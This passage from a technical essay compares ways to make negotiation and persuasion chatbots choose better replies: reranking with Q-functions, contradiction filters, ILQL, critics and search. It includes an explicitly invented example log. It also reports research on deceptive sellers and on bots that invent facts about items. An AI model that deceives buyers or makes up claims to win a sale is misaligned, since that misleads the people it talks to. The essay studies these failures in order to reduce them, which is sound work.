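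A rule that removes false candidates before scoring doesn't require this trade-off. One advantage of the penalty is that it can teach the bot to avoid situations that lead to false statements later. For example, the bot might learn not to volunteer a story about where the couch came from if buyers tend to ask follow-up questions that it can't answer truthfully.

### Tracing faults through a log of candidates

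A developer can distinguish most of these causes by keeping the information that the papers leave out. For every turn, the system should save the candidates, their scores, the selection probabilities and the reply it sent. People then check each candidate against the listing and label it for truth, and check it against the earlier conversation and label it for consistency. They shouldn't see the scores or know which candidate the bot sent. A statement that the listing neither supports nor contradicts needs its own label, because many of CHAI's made-up statements are of this kind.

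*The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a precedent for labelling individual replies. The team entered a bot in a competition where people chatted about a news article and could vote each reply up or down. The bot's candidate replies came from several kinds of model, including templates and retrieval. The team evaluated their scorers by recall@k, which in such a system is the share of turns on which a preferred reply ranks among the top k. This measures the scorer's performance separately from the quality of the reply the system sends.

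Suppose a team logs 100 turns, each from a different conversation, with five candidate replies per turn. Each candidate pairs a sentence with a price. The team labels a candidate acceptable if it is consistent and the listing supports its claims. It then generates 25 candidates for each of the same turns and labels them the same way. These invented results show how many turns had at least one acceptable candidate.

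| Reply | 5 candidates | 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 62 | 62 |
| Reply chosen by softmax | 66 | 65 |
| Highest-scored candidate | 70 | 68 |
| Best available candidate | 88 | 95 |

With five candidates, 34 of the sent replies are faulty. In 12 of these turns, no candidate was acceptable. In 13, at least one candidate was acceptable, but the highest-scored one and the one sent were both faulty. In the other nine, the highest-scored candidate was acceptable, but the random draw picked a faulty one. Greedy selection would fix those nine but would raise the number of acceptable replies only from 66 to 70, because in five other turns the draw avoided a faulty top candidate and picked an acceptable one.

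Two more checks narrow down the causes. For the 12 turns with no acceptable candidate, the team can change the prices by hand. If this makes a candidate acceptable in five turns, the price sampler caused those five failures and the language model caused the other seven. For the 13 turns with a faulty top candidate, the team can train another Q-function with a penalty for false or inconsistent statements and rescore the same candidates with it. If it ranks an acceptable reply first in eight turns, the original reward probably caused those eight failures. In the other five, the network probably can't detect the relevant difference in wording.

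| Probable cause | Faulty replies | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptable sentence at any price | 7 | Ground the proposer in the listing, or add a safe reply |
| Good sentence with the wrong price | 5 | Generate the sentence and price together |
| Fault missing from the reward | 8 | Penalty term or filter |
| Fault invisible to the Q-function | 5 | Filter |
| Unlucky draw | 9 | Less random selection, or a filter |

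With 25 candidates, the bot has an acceptable reply available in seven more turns but sends slightly fewer acceptable replies, so generating more candidates is not enough to improve what it sends.

A hundred turns are enough to find the largest problems but not to measure small differences. Softmax's four-point lead over random choice is only about one standard error. The team can remove the randomness of sampling replies by summing the logged selection probabilities of the acceptable candidates, but it still needs several hundred turns to tell whether the Q-function helps at all with truth and consistency.

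### Filters for contradictions

With five candidates, a perfect filter would raise the number of acceptable replies in the invented example from 66 to 88, more than any other single repair. It can't raise the number further because none of the candidates in the remaining 12 turns is acceptable.

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) measured this limit for chatbots of the period in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*. In a typical test, the bot has just said it is in North Carolina, and the user asks "Aren't you in South Carolina?" The bot generates ten candidates, and a classifier checks whether each one means yes or no. When the right answer was no, even the best model contradicted the bot's earlier statement in all ten candidates for about one question in ten. The buyer's challenge about the scratch was a similar question.

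The researchers report the share of lists with at least one consistent reply and the average share of consistent replies in those lists. Multiplying the two gives the success rate of a random choice. The table covers a 3-billion-parameter version of Blender, a Facebook chatbot, and averages the results for questions that need a yes and questions that need a no. The middle column is a rough calculation for an imaginary filter that passes 10% of contradictory replies and rejects 10% of consistent ones.

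| How Blender produced ten candidates | Random choice | Imperfect filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the most probable sentences | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the likeliest ones | 61% | 92% | 99.7% |
| Beam search after unlikelihood training | 89% | 92% | 92% |

Unlikelihood training teaches the model that proposes replies to assign low probabilities to contradictory ones. It helps most when there is no filter. With a perfect filter, generating varied candidates works better, because a list of ten different replies almost always includes a consistent one. With the imperfect filter, the two approaches do about equally well. The more reliable the filter, the stronger the case for varying the candidates instead of retraining the model.

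The filter's accuracy also matters more when there are more candidates. When Sato and colleagues widened the beam search from 10 to 40 candidates for a small version of DialoGPT, every list contained a consistent reply. But on questions that needed a denial, the share of consistent replies fell from 67% to 58%.

These are easy cases because the answer must be yes or no. A filter for a seller also has to detect that "a few years" and "brand new" are inconsistent. Prices are simpler, since a program can record the bot's offers and reject any increase. It is better to remove sentences that announce a price floor than to force the bot to keep to it, because the reward so strongly favours breaking it.

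The developer should apply the same filter to the candidates in the training targets, so that the Q-values don't depend on replies that the filter later blocks.

### Penalties and cleaner training data

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to make a seller more truthful. The seller, a language model, knows the true values of five features of a house and tries to persuade a buyer, played by another language model, to attend a showing. To calculate belief misalignment, the researchers measure how much further the buyer's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before it, divide by the number of the seller's messages, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. In 60 dialogues across four tasks, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deceptiveness,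 the highest of the five measures tested.

All the sellers in the table are versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for both reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
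| PPO, trained for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the model's weights after new conversations, reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The task reward fell by a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues reported no significant sacrifice in performance. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward. KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad, had a lower reward and slightly higher misalignment than the filtered version, although it was the only version in the table whose label included both goals.

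These methods all change the language model, so their results don't show how well a penalty would work in a Q-function that chooses among fixed candidates. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues is the easiest to adopt in a system like CHAI, because the developer can do it before freezing the proposer's weights. It would also address GPT-2's tendency to invent facts, which it picks up from workers playing sellers. The filtered data needs to include replies in which the seller admits to not knowing, or the model will have no truthful way to answer a question that the listing doesn't cover.

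A newer proposer won't necessarily solve the problem. In the same task, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a misalignment of 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.67 after it. Asking for truthfulness in the prompt had mixed results. Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.33 with such a prompt and 0.48 without it, but the large Llama model scored 0.75 with one. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently, and developers would need to test them to find out.

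### Grounding, prices and offensive replies

A program can extract each claim a reply makes about the item and check whether the listing supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The two chairs would fail this check. When the listing doesn't answer a question, the developer can add a standard candidate reply, such as an offer to find out. If every other reply fails the check, the system should send that candidate without using the Q-function, which was trained on sales and may score an honest "I don't know" poorly.

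A simple way to prevent errors like the $65 purchase price is to use different blanks for different kinds of price. The sampler would fill only the blank for an asking price, and the system would discard a sentence about the original cost unless the listing gives that figure. A more thorough fix is to choose the price first and have the language model write a sentence for it. The wording could then match whether the price was being lowered, kept the same or raised. Alternatively, the model can write both the price and the sentence, as Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers do. This makes mismatches less likely but gives up CHAI's separate control over prices.

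To reduce crude replies, the developer should start with the proposer. The models trained to express anger and sadness add variety, but they also give the Q-function more harmful replies to choose from. The reward does not guard against these replies, because a hostile user may respond happily to one that agrees with the hostility. Gupta and colleagues leave preventing harmful behaviour to future work and suggest adding safety constraints to the learning method. Until such constraints exist, a separate classifier can remove offensive candidates before selection, and a simple comparison with the bot's recent messages can remove repeated questions.

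## When to rerank and when to use another method

Filters and better scores improve the choice among candidates, usually called reranking, but they don't make the language model write better candidates. Reranking also takes extra computation for every reply, because the system writes several and sends only one. Other methods change how the model writes, choose a strategy before it writes, or plan ahead before each reply.

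| Method | What developers train | Work for each reply | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | A Q-function | Write and score several replies | Dialogues with known outcomes |
| Word-level guidance | A value model | Write one reply, running two models at every token | The same, plus the language model's token probabilities |
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues | The language model | Write one reply | Many successes, and access to the model's weights |
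| Retraining on replies a critic prefers | A critic and the language model | Write one reply | Dialogues with known outcomes, and the weights |
| Learning by interaction | The language model, often with a critic | Write one reply | Partners for practice conversations, and the weights |
| Choosing a strategy | A Q-function over strategies | Score the strategies, write one reply | Outcomes and a record of the strategy used |
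| Search | Nothing | Simulate many continuations | A model that can imitate the other person |

### Guiding the model word by word

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) scores tokens instead of whole replies. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, one copy of GPT-2 learns to imitate the recorded speakers. A second copy learns Q and V for every possible next token, using implicit Q-learning. To write a reply, the system multiplies the imitator's probability for each token by exp(β · (Q − V)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β gives the values more influence.

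Suppose a language model begins a seller's reply with "yes" 60% of the time and "but" 40% of the time, and Q − V is −0.1 for "yes" and 0.15 for "but". With β = 8, the probability of "but" rises to 83%.

Guidance of this kind can produce replies that would rarely appear among a reranker's candidates. If a good reply depends on three choices of wording, and the model gets each right 20% of the time, five samples include that reply only 4% of the time. If guidance raises each choice to 80%, the system writes that reply 51% of the time. But guidance requires accurate values for unfinished sentences, which are probably harder to judge than finished ones.

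The paper compares ILQL with CHAI in a game based on the Visual Dialogue dataset. The agent asks questions about a picture it can't see, and a simulated partner answers. The agent loses one point for each turn on which a program can't identify the picture from the dialogue, and two more whenever the partner answers yes or no. Judging by the scores, an agent that only imitates people gets about 2.8 yes-or-no answers per dialogue, while ILQL gets fewer than one per ten dialogues.

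In the table, scores closer to zero are better. The spread is the standard deviation of a method's score across the settings the researchers tried.

| Method | Best score | Spread | Seconds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL, word by word | −5.57 | 0.46 | 5.1 |
| CHAI, without its price component | −5.57 | 1.11 | 12.1 |
| ILQL's training rule, whole replies | −5.89 | 0.51 | 22.1 |
| Values of continuing as people did, whole replies | −7.35 | 0.21 | 20.4 |
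| Retraining GPT-2 on recorded replies weighted by value | −5.96 | 2.82 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring dialogues | −7.48 | 0.72 | – |
| Fine-tuning on all dialogues | −10.85 | – | – |

CHAI matched ILQL's best score, so the test is no evidence that reranking limits quality when the proposer already writes plenty of suitable questions. But CHAI took more than twice as long per dialogue, and its scores varied more with its settings. The researchers picked each method's best setting by its score with the simulated partner. A team without a trustworthy simulator can't do that, so it has a better chance of a good result with ILQL.

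CHAI also needed more preparation, because generating five candidates for each recorded step took over 30 hours on one GPU. ILQL doesn't need these candidates, and its conservative penalty adds little computation because it can be computed by summing over every token in the vocabulary.

The fourth row shows that the training target matters for reranking. Unlike a one-step scorer, that Q-function takes later turns into account, but it scores replies as if the agent will continue as the people in the data did. Reranking with it scored 1.5 points worse than reranking with a Q-function trained by ILQL's rule. With word-by-word guidance, the same simplification scored −5.91, only 0.3 points worse than full ILQL.

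ILQL requires the probability of each possible token, so it can't guide a model whose provider returns only text. It also divides a conversation into many more steps than reranking does. If a seller writes five replies of 20 tokens each, a reward at the end has to pass back through 100 decisions instead of five. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per token, at the first token that reward counts for about 37% of its full value. A factor of 1 would remove the discount, but the value estimates would still have to pass through every token.

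Training the Q-function can be slow. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task, while fine-tuning on successful examples took less than a day. In the original ILQL experiments, training took at most three days.

### Fine-tuning on successful dialogues

The simplest way to change the model is to fine-tune it on only the dialogues that went well. For the Visual Dialogue test, the ILQL researchers tried the top 10%, 20% and 30% of dialogues. The best version removed much of imitation's excess loss but did clearly worse than ILQL or CHAI.

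Training a model only on the most successful dialogues teaches it the bad replies in dialogues that succeeded by luck and discards the good replies in those that failed. This method can't combine a strong opening from one conversation with a strong close from another, as a Q-function learned by bootstrapping can in principle. It also discards most of the data. Keeping the top tenth of the 5,247 Craigslist training conversations would leave about 525.

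Filtering may also leave some unwanted behaviour. When the researchers trained GPT-2 only on Reddit comments that a toxicity filter had passed, its average reward was −0.74, on a scale that gave −5 for a moderately toxic comment and −10 for a toxic one. Between 7% and 15% of its comments were therefore still toxic by that filter's standard. Value guidance raised the reward to 0, as did the simpler values that assume people's usual behaviour. Planning wasn't necessary here because each comment ended the task.

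Imitation is sometimes enough. In Visual Dialogue without the penalty for yes-or-no answers, plain fine-tuning scored −5.25, filtered fine-tuning −5.07 and ILQL −5.21. The recorded speakers were already pursuing the goal well, so a value function could improve little on imitating them. A team should try both kinds of fine-tuning before building a critic, and expect a critic to help mainly when the system's goal differs from the recorded speakers' goal.

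Evidence from other work does not especially favour critics either. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts Sodhi et al. (2023) among the earlier attempts to train language models with critics that had shown no convincing improvement over standard fine-tuning.

### Retraining on what a critic or judge prefers

*GPT-Critic* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2022) uses a critic to improve the proposer itself. It generates sentences with GPT-2, selects among them with the critic's guidance, and fine-tunes GPT-2 on the selected sentences. The fine-tuned model then writes a single reply per turn. The paper reports better results than the previous best systems on the task-oriented dialogue benchmarks MultiWOZ 2.0 and ConvLab.

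Retraining the language model on the reranker's choices removes the limit set by the number of candidates. Suppose GPT-2 writes a certain good reply 5% of the time, and the critic always ranks it first. A system that chooses from five candidates will send that reply 23% of the time. If fine-tuning on these choices makes the model write the reply 23% of the time, a second round raises the figure to 72%, and a third to 99.8%. Three rounds of choosing from five have the same effect as choosing once from 125.

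Errors grow in the same way. Over three rounds, a faulty reply that the critic always ranks first would go from 1% of the model's output to 5%, then 22%, then 71%. Jang and his co-authors argue that their method essentially avoids drifting away from human language because the model learns from its own sentences. But the model can still learn fluent replies that the critic overrates, so a team working only from recordings should test the model with people after the first round.

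A good value function doesn't guarantee good results from retraining. The ILQL paper also used its best value function to retrain GPT-2 on recorded replies, giving more weight to those with higher values. The retrained model scored −5.96, compared with −5.57 for guidance, and its scores varied six times as much across settings. This is a reason to compare a retrained model with a reranker that uses the same critic, although the experiment didn't test GPT-Critic, which trains on sentences generated by the model.

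A judge can replace the critic when the recorded conversations show experts at work. *Grounded in Reality* uses 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients, 1,600 for training. At each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the important information the pharmacist went on to obtain. The retrained model gets full reward for a question that asks for a listed item, half for a relevant but less precise question, and none for an irrelevant one. It also gets no reward for the question if it wrongly decides whether to continue.

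This method splits a long conversation into separate one-turn exercises and rewards the model for doing what the person did next, without a Q-function or a simulated patient. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to stop at the right time with over 92% accuracy. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, say that a deployed version achieved higher task-success rates than human experts, but the evaluation was the company's own. The method suits records of conversations that people handled well. It would be a poor choice for records of Craigslist sellers, because it would reward the bot for copying them even when they sold too cheaply.

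In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) use a language-model judge to grade how much each message advances the speaker's goal. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with these grades and report goal completion 7.32% above GPT-4o's on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social encounters. The judge's grades vary even between nearly identical dialogues, so when several sampled messages get similar grades, the researchers ignore the grades and reward the model for following its stated strategy. Similarly, when a reranker's Q-values are almost equal, it could use another criterion, such as which reply best fits the facts.

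### Learning by interaction

ArCHer trains a critic and a language model together. The critic learns the value of whole replies, so rewards pass back one turn at a time. Its training target uses the average value of replies the current model would write, not the maximum over a few candidates. The language model then learns, token by token, to write replies that the critic rates above that average.

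The critic can reuse every earlier conversation, so training needs fewer practice conversations. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as methods that discard their data after each update. They tested it on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed ArCHer, criticise CHAI for taking its maximum Q-value over candidates from a frozen language model. In their experiments, this made the policy improve more slowly. They make the same criticism of GPT-Critic, although it fine-tunes its language model. The result is expected when a system can keep learning from new interactions, since a better model can propose replies that the frozen one rarely writes. It doesn't show that ArCHer would do better than CHAI with a fixed set of recorded dialogues, which is the setting CHAI was designed for. Zhou and colleagues describe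 a separate version of ArCHer for that setting because of the risk of overestimating Q-values.

A system trained with simulated partners can learn the wrong behavior. Training through interaction is therefore most attractive where a program can check the result, for example by comparing the order in the database with what the customer asked for.

### Letting a Q-function choose the strategy

Current large models often write well but are available only through a provider's interface. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) leaves such a model unchanged and trains a Q-function to choose its strategy. The task is to persuade a resident to leave home during a wildfire. At each turn, the Q-function scores five strategies based on the resident's recent messages. The program gives GPT-4o-mini a description of the highest-scoring strategy, along with similar past exchanges, and GPT-4o-mini writes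 a single reply.

The training conversations come from earlier experiments in which people played the fire-service operator and staff controlled five resident characters, including Bob, who didn't want to stop working, and Ross, a driver stranded with elderly passengers. Zhang and colleagues built a separate strategy from each character's conversations. They trained the Q-function with implicit Q-learning, using a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise. They don't report how many conversations they used for training.

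The researchers compared how many conversations succeeded with DiPS, with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only basic instructions, and with retrieval, which adds examples from past conversations without choosing a strategy.

| Test | DiPS | Zero-shot prompting | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| People playing the residents | 44 of 54 | 42 of 54 | 35 of 54 |
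| Revised simulation | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

DiPS succeeded in two more conversations than zero-shot prompting in both the test with people and the revised simulation, too small a difference to show a real advantage. Zhang and colleagues revised the simulator and DiPS's prompts after seeing the results with people, so the revised simulation isn't independent support. In that simulation, DiPS and zero-shot prompting each persuaded 24 of 25 residents whose characters were not in the training data, so DiPS's lead came entirely from characters it had trained on.

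The Q-function chose strategies better than chance. When the system kept the same descriptions and past exchanges but picked a strategy at random each turn, success in the revised simulation fell from 92% to 71%. Random choice also did worse by eight percentage points in each of two simpler versions of the system. But leaving the strategies out worked almost as well as choosing them with the Q-function, so the Q-function helped mostly by avoiding strategies that did harm.

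The training data may explain part of this. Each conversation is labeled only with the strategy for that resident's character, so the data contain no examples of Bob's strategy tried on Ross. The Q-function can learn which character a new resident resembles, but it has no direct evidence that one strategy works better than another with the same person. Resemblance is still a useful guide in the simulator. With the five training characters, the matching strategy succeeded in 20 of 25 trials and the others in 37 of 100. Developers should choose strategies at random in a small share of conversations to collect data on how different strategies work with similar people.

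Choosing a strategy also can't produce a reply that the model doesn't generate. Human operators had persuaded 89% of the residents in the earlier experiments, compared with 72% for the three automated operators on the same characters. A human operator had promised a van, but in one failed zero-shot conversation the model kept ordering Ross to evacuate and refused to send a vehicle, although his passengers used walkers and wheelchairs.

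### Critics that write and planners that search

In Hong and colleagues' work, the critic assesses a reply in words. It predicts what will happen after the reply, then explains whether the reply was a good choice. The training target for the prediction combines the turn that actually came next with the critic's own prediction of the rest, as a verbal version of the Bellman equation. The model uses the critic's assessment to rewrite the reply and learns to produce the rewritten version directly. One language model does all these tasks, with a different prompt for each.

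The tests included Twenty Questions and customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-5 played the other speaker in all three. The table gives success rates for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the "best sample" row, the same kind of critic chose among several sampled replies, and the model learned from the chosen reply instead of a rewritten one. PPO is the reinforcement-learning method from the previous section.

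| Method | Questions, 7B | Shop, 7B | Airline, 7B | Questions, 32B | Shop, 32B | Airline, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | 12.6% | 21% | 13% | 22.0% | 35% | 29% |
| PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| Best sample | 24.2% | 29% | 19% | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
| Rewriting | 26.0% | 42% | 22% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

GPT-5, given only a prompt, succeeded in 30.2% of the Twenty Questions games, 44% of the shop tasks and 32% of the airline tasks. After training with rewrites, the 32-billion-parameter model did better in all three, though only slightly in Twenty Questions.

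In the shopping task, rewriting clearly beat choosing the best sample when used with the smaller model. Most of the other gaps are small enough to be due to chance, given about 500 test cases per task. Hong and colleagues argue that drawing a practical number of samples doesn't explore enough of the possible replies. That fits the shopping result, since a correct action there may require several exact details. In Twenty Questions, choosing the best sample worked almost as well as rewriting.

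The researchers also tested how well each critic predicted success in 100 held-out conversations. An ordinary numerical critic explained 41% of the variance in the shop tasks and 28% in the airline tasks, compared with 33% and 26% for the trained verbal critic. A system that only has to rank finished replies should therefore start with a numerical critic. Written criticism is worthwhile when a model will use it to revise a reply. These results don't prove that either critic can rank replies within one turn, because a critic could predict outcomes largely by recognising which tasks are easy.

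These experiments used practice conversations that were either all new or half new and half stored, so they don't show that a verbal critic can learn reliably from old recordings alone.

Search needs no trained critic. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that simulates whole conversations before each reply, with one language model playing both sides, and repeatedly shifts its choices toward the dialogue acts in the best simulated conversation. On CraigslistBargain, where it plays the buyer, it closed every deal and moved the price 64% of the way from the seller's target to its own. Basic prompting closed 38% of deals and moved the price 16% of the way. The trained planner that got the best prices in the comparison closed 74% and moved the price 41% of the way. These price figures count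 a failed deal as zero.

The seller in this test ran on the same language model that the search used for its simulations, so the buyer could plan against an almost exact copy of its opponent. That is not possible when the opponent is a real person. The result shows what search can achieve with an excellent simulator, and is therefore not a fair estimate of search's advantage over a Q-function trained on recorded human conversations.

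Search also takes far more computation than reranking. With the published settings, a simple search simulates up to ten conversations of ten turns, or about 200 messages, for each decision. A deeper search simulates up to 100 conversations. Both can stop early. On charity appeals, the deeper search took 1,039 seconds and the simple one took 239, but the paper doesn't say how many replies a run covers. In bargaining, the deeper search with the same model reached agreement sooner but captured only 52% of the price range.

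### Working advice

Reranking is a good choice when a team can't retrain its language model, its logs contain the outcomes it cares about, and a few samples from the model often include a good reply. The team can check the last condition before training anything by labelling candidates, as in the previous section. The difference between the best candidate and a random one is roughly the most that reranking can gain. In the invented log, that difference was 26 acceptable replies per 100 turns.

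Reranking also makes it easy to change the goal, because a team can retrain a small Q-function and keep the same language model. To do this, the team must be able to work out the new rewards from its logs. Without retraining, an agent can do poorly under a new reward. In Visual Dialogue, the ILQL agent trained without the yes-or-no penalty scored −11.12 once the penalty applied, about as badly as imitation.

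If the language model's weights are available, fine-tuning it on successful dialogues is the first alternative to try. Training is quick, and generating a reply takes no extra computation. Fine-tuning works best when there are many successful dialogues and the people in them behaved in ways worth copying. A critic should outperform the fine-tuned model to justify its use.

Word-level guidance is better than reranking when token probabilities are available, replies are fairly short and users are waiting. Its advantage is largest when a good reply needs several uncommon word choices. For bargaining, a developer might still keep CHAI's separate price input.

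Retraining the language model with a critic becomes more attractive as traffic grows. A reranker with five candidates generates five million replies to send one million, whereas a retrained model generates one million. The saving is worthwhile only if the replies the critic scores highly have also done well in conversations with people, because retraining builds the critic's errors into the model. A team can run the reranker first, use its live results to test the critic, and then fine-tune the model on the replies that did well.

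Learning by interaction suits tasks where success can be checked reliably and the conversation partner takes little compute to simulate. It is the best way to get replies that neither the recorded speakers nor the original model would normally produce. Systems for negotiation and persuasion still need a final test with people.

A Q-function over strategies is worth trying when a large model can carry out several distinct approaches and writing five full replies would take too long or cost too much. The logs should contain different approaches used with similar people. Search is better for occasional, important decisions, such as the opening offer in a large sale, when there is time to wait and the other side is fairly predictable.

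Any of these systems that uses a current large model should first be compared with the same model given a good prompt. DiPS barely beat that baseline, which a comparison with GPT-2 alone would not have shown. A reranker should also beat random choice and a one-step scorer on the same candidates. If it can't do so with real users, the extra replies are probably not worth generating.
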